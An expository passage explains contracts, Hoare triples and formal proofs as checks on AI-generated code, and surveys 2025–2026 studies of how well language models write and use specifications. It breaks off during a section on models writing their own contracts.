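# Contracts and proofs kept beside the code as a defence against faults in AI-generated programs

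## What contracts and proofs are, and why generated code needs them

A contract is a set of machine-checkable conditions that a programmer attaches to a piece of code. Whoever uses the code must meet some of the conditions, and the code itself must meet the rest. A computer can check the conditions while the program runs and report any that are false. Alternatively, a verifier, a program that constructs mathematical proofs about other programs, can try to prove before the code runs that the conditions will hold for every permitted input. Both techniques are decades old, though only a minority of software projects go as far as proof. Both matter more now because AI models write a large share of new code, and they produce it faster than people can read it.

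### A contract for one small function

Consider a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the largest. Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2026), in *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification*, use it as their running example, in a programming language called Eiffel. In a simplified notation, the function and its contract look like this:

```
largest (a: list of integers): integer
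  require
    count(a) > 0
  do
    result := a[1]
    i := 2
    while i <= count(a)
      invariant  2 <= i <= count(a) + 1
      invariant  for every c from 1 to i-1:  a[c] <= result
      invariant  for some  c from 1 to i-1:  a[c] = result
    do
      if a[i] > result then result := a[i]
      i := i + 1
  ensure
    for every c from 1 to count(a):  a[c] <= result
    for some  c from 1 to count(a):  a[c] = result
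    a = old a
```

The line under `require` is the precondition. The caller must ensure that it is true when calling the function. An empty list has no largest element, so the function has no correct answer to return for one.

The lines under `ensure` are the postcondition, which must be true when the function returns. The first clause rules out any element greater than the result, and the second requires the result to occur in the list. Neither is enough alone, because a function that always returned the biggest number the machine can hold would satisfy the first, and a function that always returned the first element would satisfy the second. Huang and colleagues' postcondition consists of these two clauses. The third clause, in which `old a` stands for the list on entry, matters in languages where a function can change the list its caller passes in. Without it, code that overwrote the list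 with zeros and returned zero would meet the contract.

An invariant is a condition that stays true. The three in the example are loop invariants, which hold when the loop begins and after each pass. Together they mean that `result` is the largest of the elements examined so far. When the loop ends, `i` is one more than the length of the list, so every element has been examined and the invariants become the first two clauses of the postcondition. Similarly, a class invariant applies to an object, which combines data with the functions that operate on it. In a tree, for instance, a class invariant might require that if a node has a left child, that child's record of its parent points back to the node. Every function that changes the tree may assume this on entry and must leave it true on exit.

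### The Hoare triple

The logic behind all this is older than the word "contract". Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces it through three papers: one by Alan Turing in 1949, one by Robert Floyd in 1967, and one by Tony Hoare in 1969. It was Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, who supplied the notation. He wrote P{Q}R, and most authors now move the braces:

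$$\{P\}\; Q\; \{R\}$$

Here P and R are conditions and Q is a program. The triple means that if P is true before Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. For the function above, P is the precondition, Q is the body and R is the postcondition.

Hoare also gave rules for deriving triples about large programs from triples about their parts. The one for loops shows how a short argument can cover an unlimited number of cases:

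$$\text{if } \{P \wedge B\}\; S\; \{P\} \text{ then } \{P\}\; \textbf{while } B \textbf{ do } S\; \{\neg B \wedge P\}$$

S is the body of the loop, B is the test that keeps it going, and P is the loop invariant. If a single pass preserves P, then P still holds after any number of passes. When the loop ends, B is also false, because otherwise the loop would still be running. For `largest`, reasoning about one pass is therefore enough whether the list has three elements or three million.

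Hoare pointed out that the triple describes results only "provided that the program successfully terminates". His worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and while y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds one to q. He proved that at the end x = r + y × q and r is less than y. If y is zero, the loop runs forever because r never shrinks, but the triple is still true, since it concerns only runs that finish. Proving that a loop finishes also requires a loop variant, a whole-number quantity that never drops below zero and gets smaller on every pass. In `largest`, count(a) − i + 1 is such a quantity.

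### Design by contract

Hoare's triples were a tool for reasoning about programs. Bertrand Meyer made them a way of designing programs, and built the conditions into Eiffel, the language he created. Huisman, in *Design by Contract*, dates his first proposal to 1986. The standard short account is Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, which explains the idea through the example of a courier. The customer must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it across Paris within four hours, and has no duty to deal with a package that is too heavy, too big or unpaid. Each side's obligation is the other side's benefit. `largest` fits the same scheme:

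| | Obligation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Pass a list with at least one element | Gets the largest element back, with the list unchanged |
| Function | Return the largest element and leave the list alone | Need not deal with an empty list |

This division gives a rule for assigning blame, assuming the contract itself is correct. If the precondition is false when the call happens, the fault lies in the caller. If the precondition was true but the postcondition is false at the end, the fault lies in the function. Eiffel Software, the company behind the language, also attributes a broken class invariant to the function's side. So if a program crashes after calling `largest` on an empty list, the repair should be made where the call occurs, and `largest` should be left unchanged.

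Meyer's rule, which many programmers resist, is that a condition belongs either in the precondition or in an ordinary `if` inside the function, never in both. He advised choosing whichever makes the whole program simplest. This contradicts defensive programming, the common advice to have every function check its inputs even if its callers already have. Meyer thought that made software worse, because each redundant check adds code that can itself go wrong. A violated contract always means that some piece of software has a bug, so contracts are the wrong tool for catching a user's typing mistakes, which a working program should expect and handle with ordinary code.

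### Three uses of one contract

The same contract can serve as documentation, a run-time check and a statement to prove. In 1969, Hoare recommended such conditions as the most rigorous way to document what a routine is for and how to use it. In *Assertions*, Hoare (2003) added that sufficiently strong conditions give the programmers on both sides of an interface everything they need to know about each other's code, even before that code exists. When a contract is used as a run-time check, the computer evaluates each clause at the call or return and stops or reports a failure if the clause is false. These checks slow the program, and Eiffel programmers can turn them on or off. When a contract is used as a statement to prove, a verifier derives logical formulas from the code and contract and tries to prove them.

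Run-time checks and tests, unlike proofs, cover only the inputs that actually occur. Huang and colleagues illustrate this by planting a fault in their version of the function. The loop stops one step too early, as if the condition above were `i < count(a)`, so it never reaches the last element. Given 5, 3, 8, 2, the faulty function returns 8, which is correct. Given 0, 1, it returns 0, which violates the first clause of the postcondition. The result is wrong only when the largest number is last and appears nowhere else in the list. Random testing would find this fault quickly, since about one in ten random ten-element lists has its maximum at the end. It would probably never find a fault that shows on only one particular list, because there are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ lists of ten 32-bit integers.

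A proof covers all possible inputs at once. It fails for the faulty loop regardless of which lists anyone tested, because the invariants no longer imply the postcondition. But a failed proof is less informative than a failed test. When Huang and colleagues ran their verifier on the faulty function, it reported that the postcondition "may be violated". The same message can appear when the code is correct but the verifier hasn't found a proof. Even when a proof succeeds, its guarantee holds only if the compiler and hardware behave as assumed. Some requirements, such as speed, are also hard to put in a contract.

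### Why generated code changes the case

For most of the history of contracts, programmers had an alternative that took less work. One person wrote the code, a colleague read it, and one of them wrote some tests. AI models can make each of these steps less reliable.

AI may generate more code than people can carefully read. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, describe a compiler that Anthropic published, to which its model Claude contributed 3,957 changes and nearly 500,000 lines in a few weeks. They think it unlikely that anyone reviewed all of it thoroughly, and it is hard to see how anyone could have. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 proposed changes to public projects from December 2024 to July 2025, most of them from coding agents, AI systems that edit and run code on their own. He concluded that human attention was becoming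 the scarce resource.

Tests have a different problem. An agent often writes the tests for its own code, and the two can share a mistake. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that alternates between writing tests and writing code. In most of its failures, the code passed the system's own tests but failed the project's hidden ones, because the code and the system's tests reflected the same misreading of the task. Tests that people write also leave gaps. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed AI patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. After adjustment for how often they rejected human patches, they would have accepted only about half as many as the test scores implied. Some rejections were about style, but others were for patches that did not fix the problem. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and none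 of the models had a chance to respond to the reviewers.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides the best recent measurement of faults. It turned stretches of the history of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. Ten agents worked through the chains, with each request building on the code left by the last. Hidden tests recorded the outcome, and the agents received no feedback. Agents completed about 95% of requests given one at a time on sound code, but only 66% to 84% of requests within the chains, depending on the model. On average, the finished project passed all its hidden tests in 51% of attempts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 67%. Agents reported a request as done once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake, and requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as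 those that started from clean code. Asking an agent to review finished code helped little, as the verdicts were right 53% of the time.

An external check did help. A message saying only that verification had failed, followed by one attempt at repair, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The check was a set of hidden tests, so the result supports independent checking in general but does not show how much a contract would add.

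Generated code is not necessarily worse than human code, line for line. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite ten standard Linux utilities from their manuals, then tested the originals and the rewrites with random input. The AI versions were typically as reliable as the human ones, and often more so. They had fewer memory errors but more hangs, such as infinite loops. A Hoare triple does not exclude hangs, so a contract for generated code also needs a proof of termination. In Kraishan's data, projects later reverted 11.5% of human changes, 6.1% of changes by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of changes by another agent, Devin. Some faults are also of a kind that a contract could not catch. Liu and colleagues found that between 7.5% and 14.8% of each assistant's changes introduced a problem that automatic code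 analysis could detect, but 89% of those problems were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without making it wrong. The argument for contracts on generated code therefore rests on the volume of that code and the lack of an independent check, and it would hold even if models made somewhat fewer mistakes per line than people do.

### From probable to provable

Meyer himself has made the fullest case for joining the two technologies. A language model, argues Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, computes the most likely answer, which need not be the right one. In translation or medical imaging that is acceptable, because a tool that errs less often than the alternative is an improvement. He grants that it is acceptable for casual software too, such as a demonstration for investors. For business and safety-critical systems he thinks it is not, and his main reason is arithmetic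 that he takes from a 1970 text by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. If a system has N modules and each is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then the whole is correct with probability

$$p^N$$

With p at 99.9% and a thousand modules, that is 37%. With five thousand modules it is below 1%.

The formula oversimplifies. It treats any fault as total failure, though many faults never affect a user. It also assumes that faults are independent, but Cuadron and Gupta's agents failed more often when something they were building on was already broken, so the problem is worse than the formula suggests. Still, faults do compound. Their agents failed about 3% to 6% of requests at each step, and over twenty steps that rate explains why only 39% of attempts had no failures.

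Proofs can be combined without multiplying probabilities. Hoare observed in 1969 that once someone has proved that a routine meets its conditions, that result can serve as a step in the proof of any program that calls the routine. A program made of a thousand proved modules is therefore proved as well, provided the modules' calls respect one another's preconditions.

Meyer recommends building a program and its specification together in small steps, rather than writing a full specification and expecting a proved program to be generated from it. At each step, the programmer specifies a little, implements a little, tries to prove it, and corrects whichever of the two is wrong. Meyer calls this "vibe-contracting", after "vibe coding", the practice of describing a program to an AI model and accepting what it produces. The model would propose parts of the contract as well as the code, especially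 loop invariants, which many programmers find daunting. Delegating invariants is safe because a wrong one only makes the proof fail. Delegating postconditions is riskier because a verifier will accept code that meets a wrong one.

The standing objection to contracts is that they shift the difficulty of programming to the specification instead of removing it. Meyer argues that writing down exactly what a program should do is as hard as writing the program, though in a different way. Long before language models, he called this perhaps the most difficult problem in making software reliable, in a passage that appears in Trinity College Dublin's *Design by Contract*. Human programmers fill the gaps in a loose specification with common sense. If a model generates code from the specification, the gaps may remain, and Meyer warns that models can now hallucinate specifications as well as programs.

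How much that matters depends on the function. `largest` is a favourable case. Its three-line postcondition mentions neither the loop nor its counter `i`, so a person can check it without following an algorithm, and it fits every possible implementation. For a tax calculation with many exceptions, an exact statement of the right answer may be about as long as the code and no easier to read. Dijkstra's arithmetic also applies to contracts, with p now the chance that a given contract captures what its author meant. And if one model writes both the code and the contract from the same misreading of a request, the proof can succeed on a program that does the wrong thing, just as *TDD-Agent*'s code passed *TDD-Agent*'s tests.

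## Writing a contract that says what was meant

The best time to write a contract is before the code exists. Someone writing a contract from existing code can easily mistake what the code does for what it should do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example from a programming contest in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each higher order adds every cell that shares a side with the previous shape. The task is to count the cells for a given order n. One program in their collection correctly returns 2n(n − 1) + 1 (1, 5, 13 and so on). When they showed GPT-5.5 only this program and asked for a contract, the model wrote a postcondition requiring the result to equal the same formula, and the verifier proved it immediately.

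That proof compares a formula with itself. If the programmer had typed n + 1 instead of n − 1, a contract copied from the code would contain the same error, and the proof would still succeed. When GPT-5.5 also had the problem statement, it defined the count recursively, as the statement does. Such a contract would expose the error, but the verifier could not complete the proof even for the correct program.

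A contract written before the code cannot be copied from it, but it can still be wrong, either by rejecting correct code or by accepting faulty code.

### Sound and complete contracts

Write D for the set of inputs that the function is meant to handle, and f for a reference function that gives the correct output f(x) for every x in D. Write Q(x, y) for the postcondition, which is true or false of an input x and an output y. Assume for now that the precondition is true of exactly the inputs in D. The contract is sound if correct code never violates it:

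$$\text{for every } x \in D:\quad Q(x, f(x)) \text{ is true}$$

It is complete if every faulty implementation g violates it on at least one permitted input:

$$\text{if } g(x) \neq f(x) \text{ for some } x \in D, \text{ then } Q(x', g(x')) \text{ is false for some } x' \in D$$

If a contract has both properties, then for each permitted x the postcondition is true of f(x) and of no other output. To see why, suppose that some wrong output y also passed for an input x₀. An implementation that returns y at x₀ and agrees with f everywhere else would be faulty but never violate the contract, so the contract would not be complete.

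Some tasks have several correct outputs. If a program sorts employees by age, two people of the same age can go in either order, unless whoever asked for the program wants them kept in their original order. f(x) is then a set of acceptable outputs, and the postcondition should be true of exactly those outputs.

The contract for `largest` becomes incomplete if either of its first two clauses is missing. An extra clause requiring a non-negative result would make it unsound, because the largest of −5, −2 and −10 is −2. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, consider an incomplete contract more dangerous than an unsound one. An unsound clause raises a false alarm that leads someone to investigate and fix it, whereas an incomplete contract gives no sign that anything is wrong.

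A precondition can also be too weak or too strong. If `largest` had no precondition, a test could pass it an empty list and report a fault in a correct function. If the precondition required every element to be positive, a proof would cover only lists of positive numbers, and the function could return anything for other lists.

Before the code exists, f is usually only an idea in somebody's head, so researchers who grade contracts need a substitute for it. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) uses code from established projects as the reference. It counts a set of postconditions as sound if that code never violates them while running the project's own tests, and as complete if they also catch all of about two dozen mutants, which are copies of the code that each contain a small planted fault. Both measures are estimates, since the tests may miss the input that exposes an unsound clause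 and the mutants are only a sample of the possible faults. Someone writing a contract can do a similar check by hand by listing a few inputs with their right answers and some plausible wrong ones, then checking that the contract accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones.

### Sorting, clause by clause

Suppose someone asks for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers into increasing order. For the input 3, 1, 2, the only correct output is 1, 2, 3. The table shows which outputs pass three candidate postconditions.

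| Output for 3, 1, 2 | Same length | Same length and in order | In order, with the same elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | fails | fails | fails |
| 3, 1, 2 | passes | fails | fails |
| 3, 2, 1 | passes | fails | fails |
| 0, 0, 0 | passes | passes | fails |
| 1, 2, 4 | passes | passes | fails |
| 1, 2, 3 | passes | passes | passes |

Suppose a sorting function is given 3, 1, 2. A contract that requires only that the output have the same length as the input catches a function that loses an element and very little else. Any three numbers pass, so a function that returned its input unchanged would meet the contract. Requiring the output to be in order excludes 3, 1, 2 and 3, 2, 1. But a function that returned three zeros would still pass, as would one that changed the 3 to a 4 while sorting, because the contract doesn't connect the numbers in the output with those in the input. Requiring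 the output to have the same elements as the input makes that connection. The numbers 3, 1 and 2 can be arranged in six orders, and only one is increasing, so only 1, 2, 3 meets the full contract.

In the notation used for `largest`, the finished contract is:

```
sort (a: list of integers): list of integers
  ensure
    for every i from 1 to count(result)-1:  result[i] <= result[i+1]
    for every value v:  occurrences(v, result) = occurrences(v, a)
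```

"Same elements" has to mean that each value occurs equally often in both lists. If it meant only that every value in one list must appear somewhere in the other, 1, 2, 2 would pass as the sorted form of 2, 1, 1. Lists with equal counts also have equal lengths, so the contract no longer needs the clause about length.

Writing `<` instead of `<=` makes this contract unsound if the input can contain duplicates. Correct code still satisfies it on 3, 1, 2 but violates it on 2, 1, 2, because the sorted list, 1, 2, 2, has two equal neighbours. `<` is sound if the precondition rules out duplicates, as it does in Prasetya and colleagues' own sorting example.

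The same clauses also work for more unusual requests. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) specifies a function that sorts only the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leaves the rest where they were. Given 9, 1, 2, 3, it should return 3, 1, 2, 9. The specification requires that the output contain the same elements as the input, that the other positions keep their values, and that the elements at every third position be in order. It does not mention any sorting method, so every correct implementation satisfies it.

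### How well models write contracts

Contracts like these take skilled people a long time to write. Yang and colleagues needed several person-weeks of expert effort to write and cross-check specifications for 164 short functions. A model can draft a contract in seconds. Three studies from 2026 bear most directly on how often such drafts are right.

| Study | Tasks | What the models saw | Models | Wrong behaviour to catch |
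|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasetya and colleagues | 40 short Python functions | A description in English, with examples | 24, none newer than spring 2025 | Wrong outputs, some handwritten and some from mutants |
| Zhang and Zhai | 420 functions from 121 open-source Python and Java projects | Comments, code, or both | 5, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mutants of the projects' code |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,403 C programs for 500 contest problems | The problem statement, the code, or both | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro | Real mistakes by human programmers |

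None of the three measured whether a model's contract catches the mistakes that models make when they write code.

Prasetya and colleagues came closest to testing how models write contracts before any code exists, since their models never saw the program. They asked each model to state the postcondition in English and then write it as a Python function that returns true or false. They repeated each request ten times and compared the answers with their own solutions on more than two thousand test cases. Many wrong answers were nearly right, and the proprietary models produced valid conditions for most tasks. Models did better on preconditions than on postconditions, partly because most of the preconditions were simple, and they struggled most when a condition needed an explicit loop or recursion.

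All 24 models failed one task, which asked for the string with the longest "stutter", defined in the description as a run of the same letter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 93% of the tests, but they treated "11" as a stutter even though 1 is not a letter. Prasetya and colleagues admit that a human programmer might also miss this. Newer models would probably do better on these tasks, but a detail that careful people overlook is likely to remain a risk.

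The study's handwritten tests exercised every branch of the reference programs, which most projects would consider thorough. But when the researchers added automatically generated tests, 9.6% of the Claude 3.7 answers that had looked correct turned out to be wrong. A handful of examples will catch a badly wrong draft contract but may miss one that is slightly wrong.

The functions in Zhang and Zhai's benchmark are longer and often depend on other parts of a project. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a sound set of postconditions in 62.9% of attempts and a complete one in 20.7%. GPT-5's rates were 48.3% and 25.5%. These figures are averages over attempts in which the model saw the comments, the code or both, so they are not success rates for turning plain language into contracts. The gap between soundness and completeness was widest when the models had only the comments.

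Zhang and Zhai then examined 50 unsound sets. In 54%, the model had misused the contract language. A typical Java mistake was to apply the operator `\old`, which retrieves a value from before the function ran, to variables that did not exist until afterwards. In another 34%, the contracts required behaviour that neither the code nor the documentation supported. Misuse of the language is fairly easy to fix. Zhang and Zhai report that adding a short guide on the contract language to the prompt raised Claude's share of sound sets from 62.9% to 81.4%. Its share of complete sets rose only to 28.3%.

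So incompleteness is the more persistent problem. Zhang and Zhai looked at 50 cases in which a sound set had missed a mutant, and in 78% the postconditions constrained the returned value too loosely. They might check its type or rough range without checking the calculation itself, which is the "same length" mistake again. The value was often a number or something equally simple, so complicated data was not the cause.

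Wang and colleagues gave three models a problem statement and a faulty program, without revealing that the program was faulty, and asked for a contract. A contract that matches the problem statement should make the faulty program's proof fail. Each model wrote a contract that the researchers could classify as matching for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs. The true rate may be higher, particularly for GPT-5.5, because the researchers' automatic method could not classify 42% of that model's well-formed contracts. They had also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which probably lowered the scores.

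Across the three models, 185 contracts passed verification on a faulty program, about 7% of all attempts. The researchers classified 74 of these as too weak to expose the fault. The other 111 repeated the code's error. GPT-5.5, the stronger model, produced fewer of these false passes, but a larger share of them repeated the error (27, against 6 that were too weak).

However, hiding the code lowered the rate of completed proofs. On correct programs, the models' contracts led to a completed proof in 23% of cases when the models saw only the code, 18% when they saw the code and the problem statement, and 9% when they saw the statement and the function's header. These rates partly measure how easy a contract is to prove, as the rhombus example shows. A proof also needs loop invariants, and nobody can write those before the loop exists. It therefore makes sense to settle preconditions and postconditions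 from the requirement first, and to add the invariants once there is code.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of this order. The model first reasoned about preconditions and postconditions from the problem statement alone, then wrote the full contract with the code in view. This raised the number of faithful contracts for faulty programs only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 attempts. Repeated repair, guided by the verifier's messages and a model acting as judge, raised it to 799, though GPT-5.5 did best after the first round of repair and then got worse. The results suggest that writing the conditions first achieves little if the model can revise them to suit the code, as it could here. The experiment did not test what would happen if the conditions could not be changed after the model saw the program.

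Percentages from different studies are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues scored six models at only 1.22% to 28.05%, even though their prompts included correct code. Their method accepted a specification only if a model could also prove that it allowed each correct test case. When they put their own expert specifications through that step, only 30.49% passed with the best model as prover. The low scores therefore reflect weak proving as well as weak specifications.

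On this evidence, a model is useful for drafting contracts but unreliable as the final authority on them. It can write much of the notation that puts programmers off, but neither it nor a verifier can settle a decision that the request left open.

### Settling what people want

Intent formalization is the task of turning what a person wants, usually expressed in loose everyday language, into statements that a machine can check. Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research has been one of its main advocates. A summary by the company OwnYourAI describes a spectrum from simple input-output examples to complete specifications from which a tool can generate provably correct code. The sorting table above is near the beginning of that spectrum, and the two-clause contract is further along.

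The hardest part is confirming that a formal statement matches what the user wanted. No proof can do this, because what the user wanted has no formal version to compare against. Examples help, since people who cannot read a formula can usually judge a particular output. A model could look for an input on which two readings of the request give different answers, and ask the user which answer is right. For the stutter task, asking "Does 11 count?" would have resolved the ambiguity that led Claude and Gemini to fail.

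People can also state their intent through the program's own interface. *FlowCheck* (Wu, 2026) describes a language for specifying where information should go in a web application. For instance, a user might specify that the address typed into a form must reach the order confirmation, and could then inspect that rule on the screen without reading code. FlowCheck translates such rules into an automatic analysis of the program. Wu planted 30 violations in four applications that Claude Code had generated, and the analysis flagged all 30 with no false alarms. Three models that Wu prompted to look for bugs in the same code were significantly less accurate. However, the planted faults were not mistakes the model had made itself. Rules about where information goes also leave much of a program's intended behaviour unspecified. For example, a price can reach the total and still be added up wrongly.

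Microsoft Research's *DeepTest* (2026) infers specifications from an existing program, and developers can correct any that do not match their intent.

### PDD Kit

GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) is the most explicit attempt to build this into a team's routine. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, developed the kit for proof-driven development (PDD) with Microsoft Research. It runs inside Chopin, GitHub Next's shared environment in which teams and AI agents plan software together. Its design starts from the premise that a written plan does not bind an agent to follow it. Like GitHub's related Spec Kit, it begins with a description of what to build. Spec Kit produces a text document in each phase to guide the agent, whereas PDD Kit turns part of the description into conditions that a verifier can enforce.

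The team first states what it wants in plain language. GitHub Next's example is "Only admin accounts get admin tokens", where a token is a digital pass a program issues at login. The kit then reads the existing code and asks the team the questions a careful reviewer would ask. It records the answers in an "intent artifact", a document that connects the plain-language request with the formal specification. The plan also marks which parts of the system the team will have to take on trust. Two reviewers must approve the plan.

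The kit then writes whatever it can as `requires` and `ensures` clauses, the preconditions and postconditions of Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. It uses tests to check requirements that are not suited to proof, such as those that depend on an outside cryptography library or on the user interface. After the agent has written the code, Verus tries to prove that it meets the clauses, and a language model reviews the result for gaps. Gaps go back to the agent, while contradictions in the specification go back to the team for a decision. The finished change comes with a record of how each result was checked.

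The token example shows why the questions matter. Translated directly, the rule becomes something like this:

```
issue_token (account): token
  ensure
    if result is an admin token then account is an admin
```

This clause is sound but incomplete. A function that gave every user an ordinary token would satisfy it and lock administrators out of their tools. The team presumably also wants administrators to receive admin tokens, perhaps with exceptions for suspended accounts. The plain-language sentence does not settle any of this, and only the team can decide.

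GitHub Next warns that a model writing its own specification tends to produce conditions that "verify but rule out almost nothing", a problem that audits of passed proofs try to detect. The approval step is meant to prevent this, but GitHub Next says users need no background in formal methods, so many reviewers will approve an English description without being able to check the Verus clauses made from it. Prasetya and colleagues found that models doing this kind of translation were nearly right and occasionally wrong. Reviewers could check the translation if they were shown a few outputs that each clause allows and a few that it forbids.

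GitHub Next labels PDD Kit a prototype, and the public evidence for it seems to be one demonstration by its makers. According to Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), an automated French summary of a Microsoft Research post, the team tried it on Pet Store, a demonstration shop written in Rust. They formally verified the login logic and found existing bugs. The developer reviewed the intent and did not read the generated code line by line. This shows that the process can work on one small component. It was not a controlled evaluation, so it does not show how often reviewers approve a wrong specification or whether the same hours of ordinary review and testing would have found the same bugs.

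## Giving the contract to the model that writes the code

The easiest way to use a contract is to paste it into the prompt. Some studies found that this made the code more correct, while one found that it reduced correctness by up to 31 percentage points, even with expert contracts. A contract in the prompt has a larger effect on whether the code rejects forbidden inputs, though code from the models tested still accepted about half of them.

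### Rejecting forbidden inputs

*ContractEval* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark earlier called PACT, measures whether generated code enforces preconditions. It builds on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two standard collections of short Python tasks. Many of the tasks specify valid inputs with assertions, which are lines that stop the program if a condition is false. But the collections' own tests use only valid inputs, so a program can pass them all without checking its inputs.

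One task asks for the curved surface area of a cone with radius r and height h. Its four assertions require r and h to be numbers and to be greater than zero. To produce inputs that break such assertions, the researchers first had a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, translate them into logical constraints. They then gave the constraints to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas. For assertions a₁ to aₙ and a chosen set V of assertions to break, the solver looks for an input x such that

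$$\bigwedge_{i \in V} \neg a_i(x) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i \notin V} a_i(x)$$

The input x breaks every assertion in V and satisfies all the others. There are 2ⁿ − 1 choices of V, or 15 for the cone. The solver discards the impossible ones, such as those that require a radius to be greater than zero without being a number. Others make good tests. For example, a radius of −1 with a height of 2 breaks exactly one assertion, and code that lacks that check returns a negative area.

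The solver produced inputs that met its targets more precisely than those o4-mini produced when asked to generate inputs directly. The researchers then kept an input only if the reference program finished normally on it with the assertions removed and failed with them in place. They also dropped tasks whose assertions did not match the description, which left 364 tasks.

Five small open models wrote code from three kinds of prompt: the task alone, the task with its contract described in English, and the task with that description plus a few forbidden inputs marked as errors. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved on valid inputs and the share of forbidden inputs its code rejected.

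| Model | Solved: task alone | Solved: with description | Solved: with description and examples | Rejected: with description | Rejected: with description and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B distilled) | 81% | 73% | 71% | 27% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82% | 75% | 70% | 23% | 49% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 75% | 71% | 73% | 41% | 51% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 76% | 71% | 73% | 38% | 51% |
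| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 71% | 70% | 24% | 52% |

When the prompt contained only the task, no model wrote code that rejected any forbidden input. In a preliminary experiment, adding examples of contract violations without describing the contract also scored zero. The description therefore matters most, but adding examples to it helps a lot. In one task, the code had to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. With only the contract description, DeepSeek wrote code that checked the lengths of the two inputs but not whether they were strings. It added the missing check when the prompt also showed a call with the numbers 2.0 and 3.0 ending in an error.

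Every model solved fewer tasks with a contract in the prompt, by about six percentage points on average with examples included. One model added the right assertions to a function meant to square the numbers at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, but its code did not square those at positions 0 and 12. Having the model write the program first and add the checks in a second turn recovered about two points on average, though in most cases the code then rejected fewer forbidden inputs.

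Under Meyer's rule, a condition belongs either in the precondition or in the function's own code. A function that leaves out these checks is therefore not faulty, because its caller is responsible for the precondition. ContractEval thus measures whether models add run-time checks, and the score of zero is partly due to prompts that had no instruction to add them. Many of the checks also concern types, which a compiler would enforce in a language such as Java or Rust. None of the five models was close to the best available, so a current model might follow the description more fully.

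### Correct contracts and correct answers

A program can check its inputs and still return a wrong answer. To test whether a contract helps a model avoid such errors, researchers can give the model a contract known to be correct and count how often its code passes tests.

*VERINA* (2025) gave models the specification in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and found that a correct specification consistently improved the code. Newcomb (2025), in *A Study of Preconditions and Postconditions as Design Constraints*, tested six models on writing whole classes. Adding preconditions and postconditions raised their first-try accuracy, and the gain was clearest in Python and largest for the weaker models.

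However, the largest of these experiments found the opposite effect. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,006 programming-contest problems to solve in Rust. Experts had validated a Verus contract for each problem. Adding the contract to the problem statement lowered the share of correct programs for all ten models, by between 4 and 31 percentage points. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.5% to 84.5%, and it solved 77.4% when given the contract without the problem statement.

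Much of the damage seems to come from the notation. Verus contracts use number types that exist only in ghost code, the part of a program that is used for the proof and removed before the program runs. The models often copied these types into the executable code, which then failed to compile even when the algorithm was right. Contest statements are also already precise, so a contract probably told GPT-5.5 little that it did not already know. A contract can clarify more when the request is vague and the model is weaker, which fits Newcomb's results.

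Who wrote the contract also matters. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) had four models write code and enough of a proof for a verifier to accept it, on 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. Without any repair, 71% of programs passed when the model wrote its own contract, and about 87% passed when it used one the researchers had curated. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the programs were checked against different contracts. In Rust, Kimi-K2.7-Code passed on 91 of 100 problems with either kind of contract, but when it wrote its own, only 57 programs both passed and had a contract that covered everything the problem required.

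### Letting the model write the contract first

Most requests arrive without a contract, so the practical question is often whether a model should write one for itself before it writes the code. Gidey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Specifications, Better Code*, tested this on 1,007 contest problems. Their system, CG², represents a contract as structured data. It has an interface, preconditions, postconditions and invariants, and each clause appears both as a formal expression and in English. In roughly that format, part of the contract for `largest` would be:

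```
"preconditions": [
  { "id": "PRE1",
    "expression": "len(a) > 0",
    "description": "The list has at least one element." } ],
"postconditions": [
  { "id": "POST1",
    "expression": "all(x <= result for x in a)",
    "description": "No element is greater than the result." },
  { "id": "POST2",
    "expression": "result in a",
    "description": "The result occurs in the list." } ]
```

The researchers fine-tuned a copy of each model to write such contracts, using 2,165 examples that GPT-4o-mini had drafted and people had reviewed. The unmodified model then wrote the code from the problem and the contract, so any improvement had to come from the contract.

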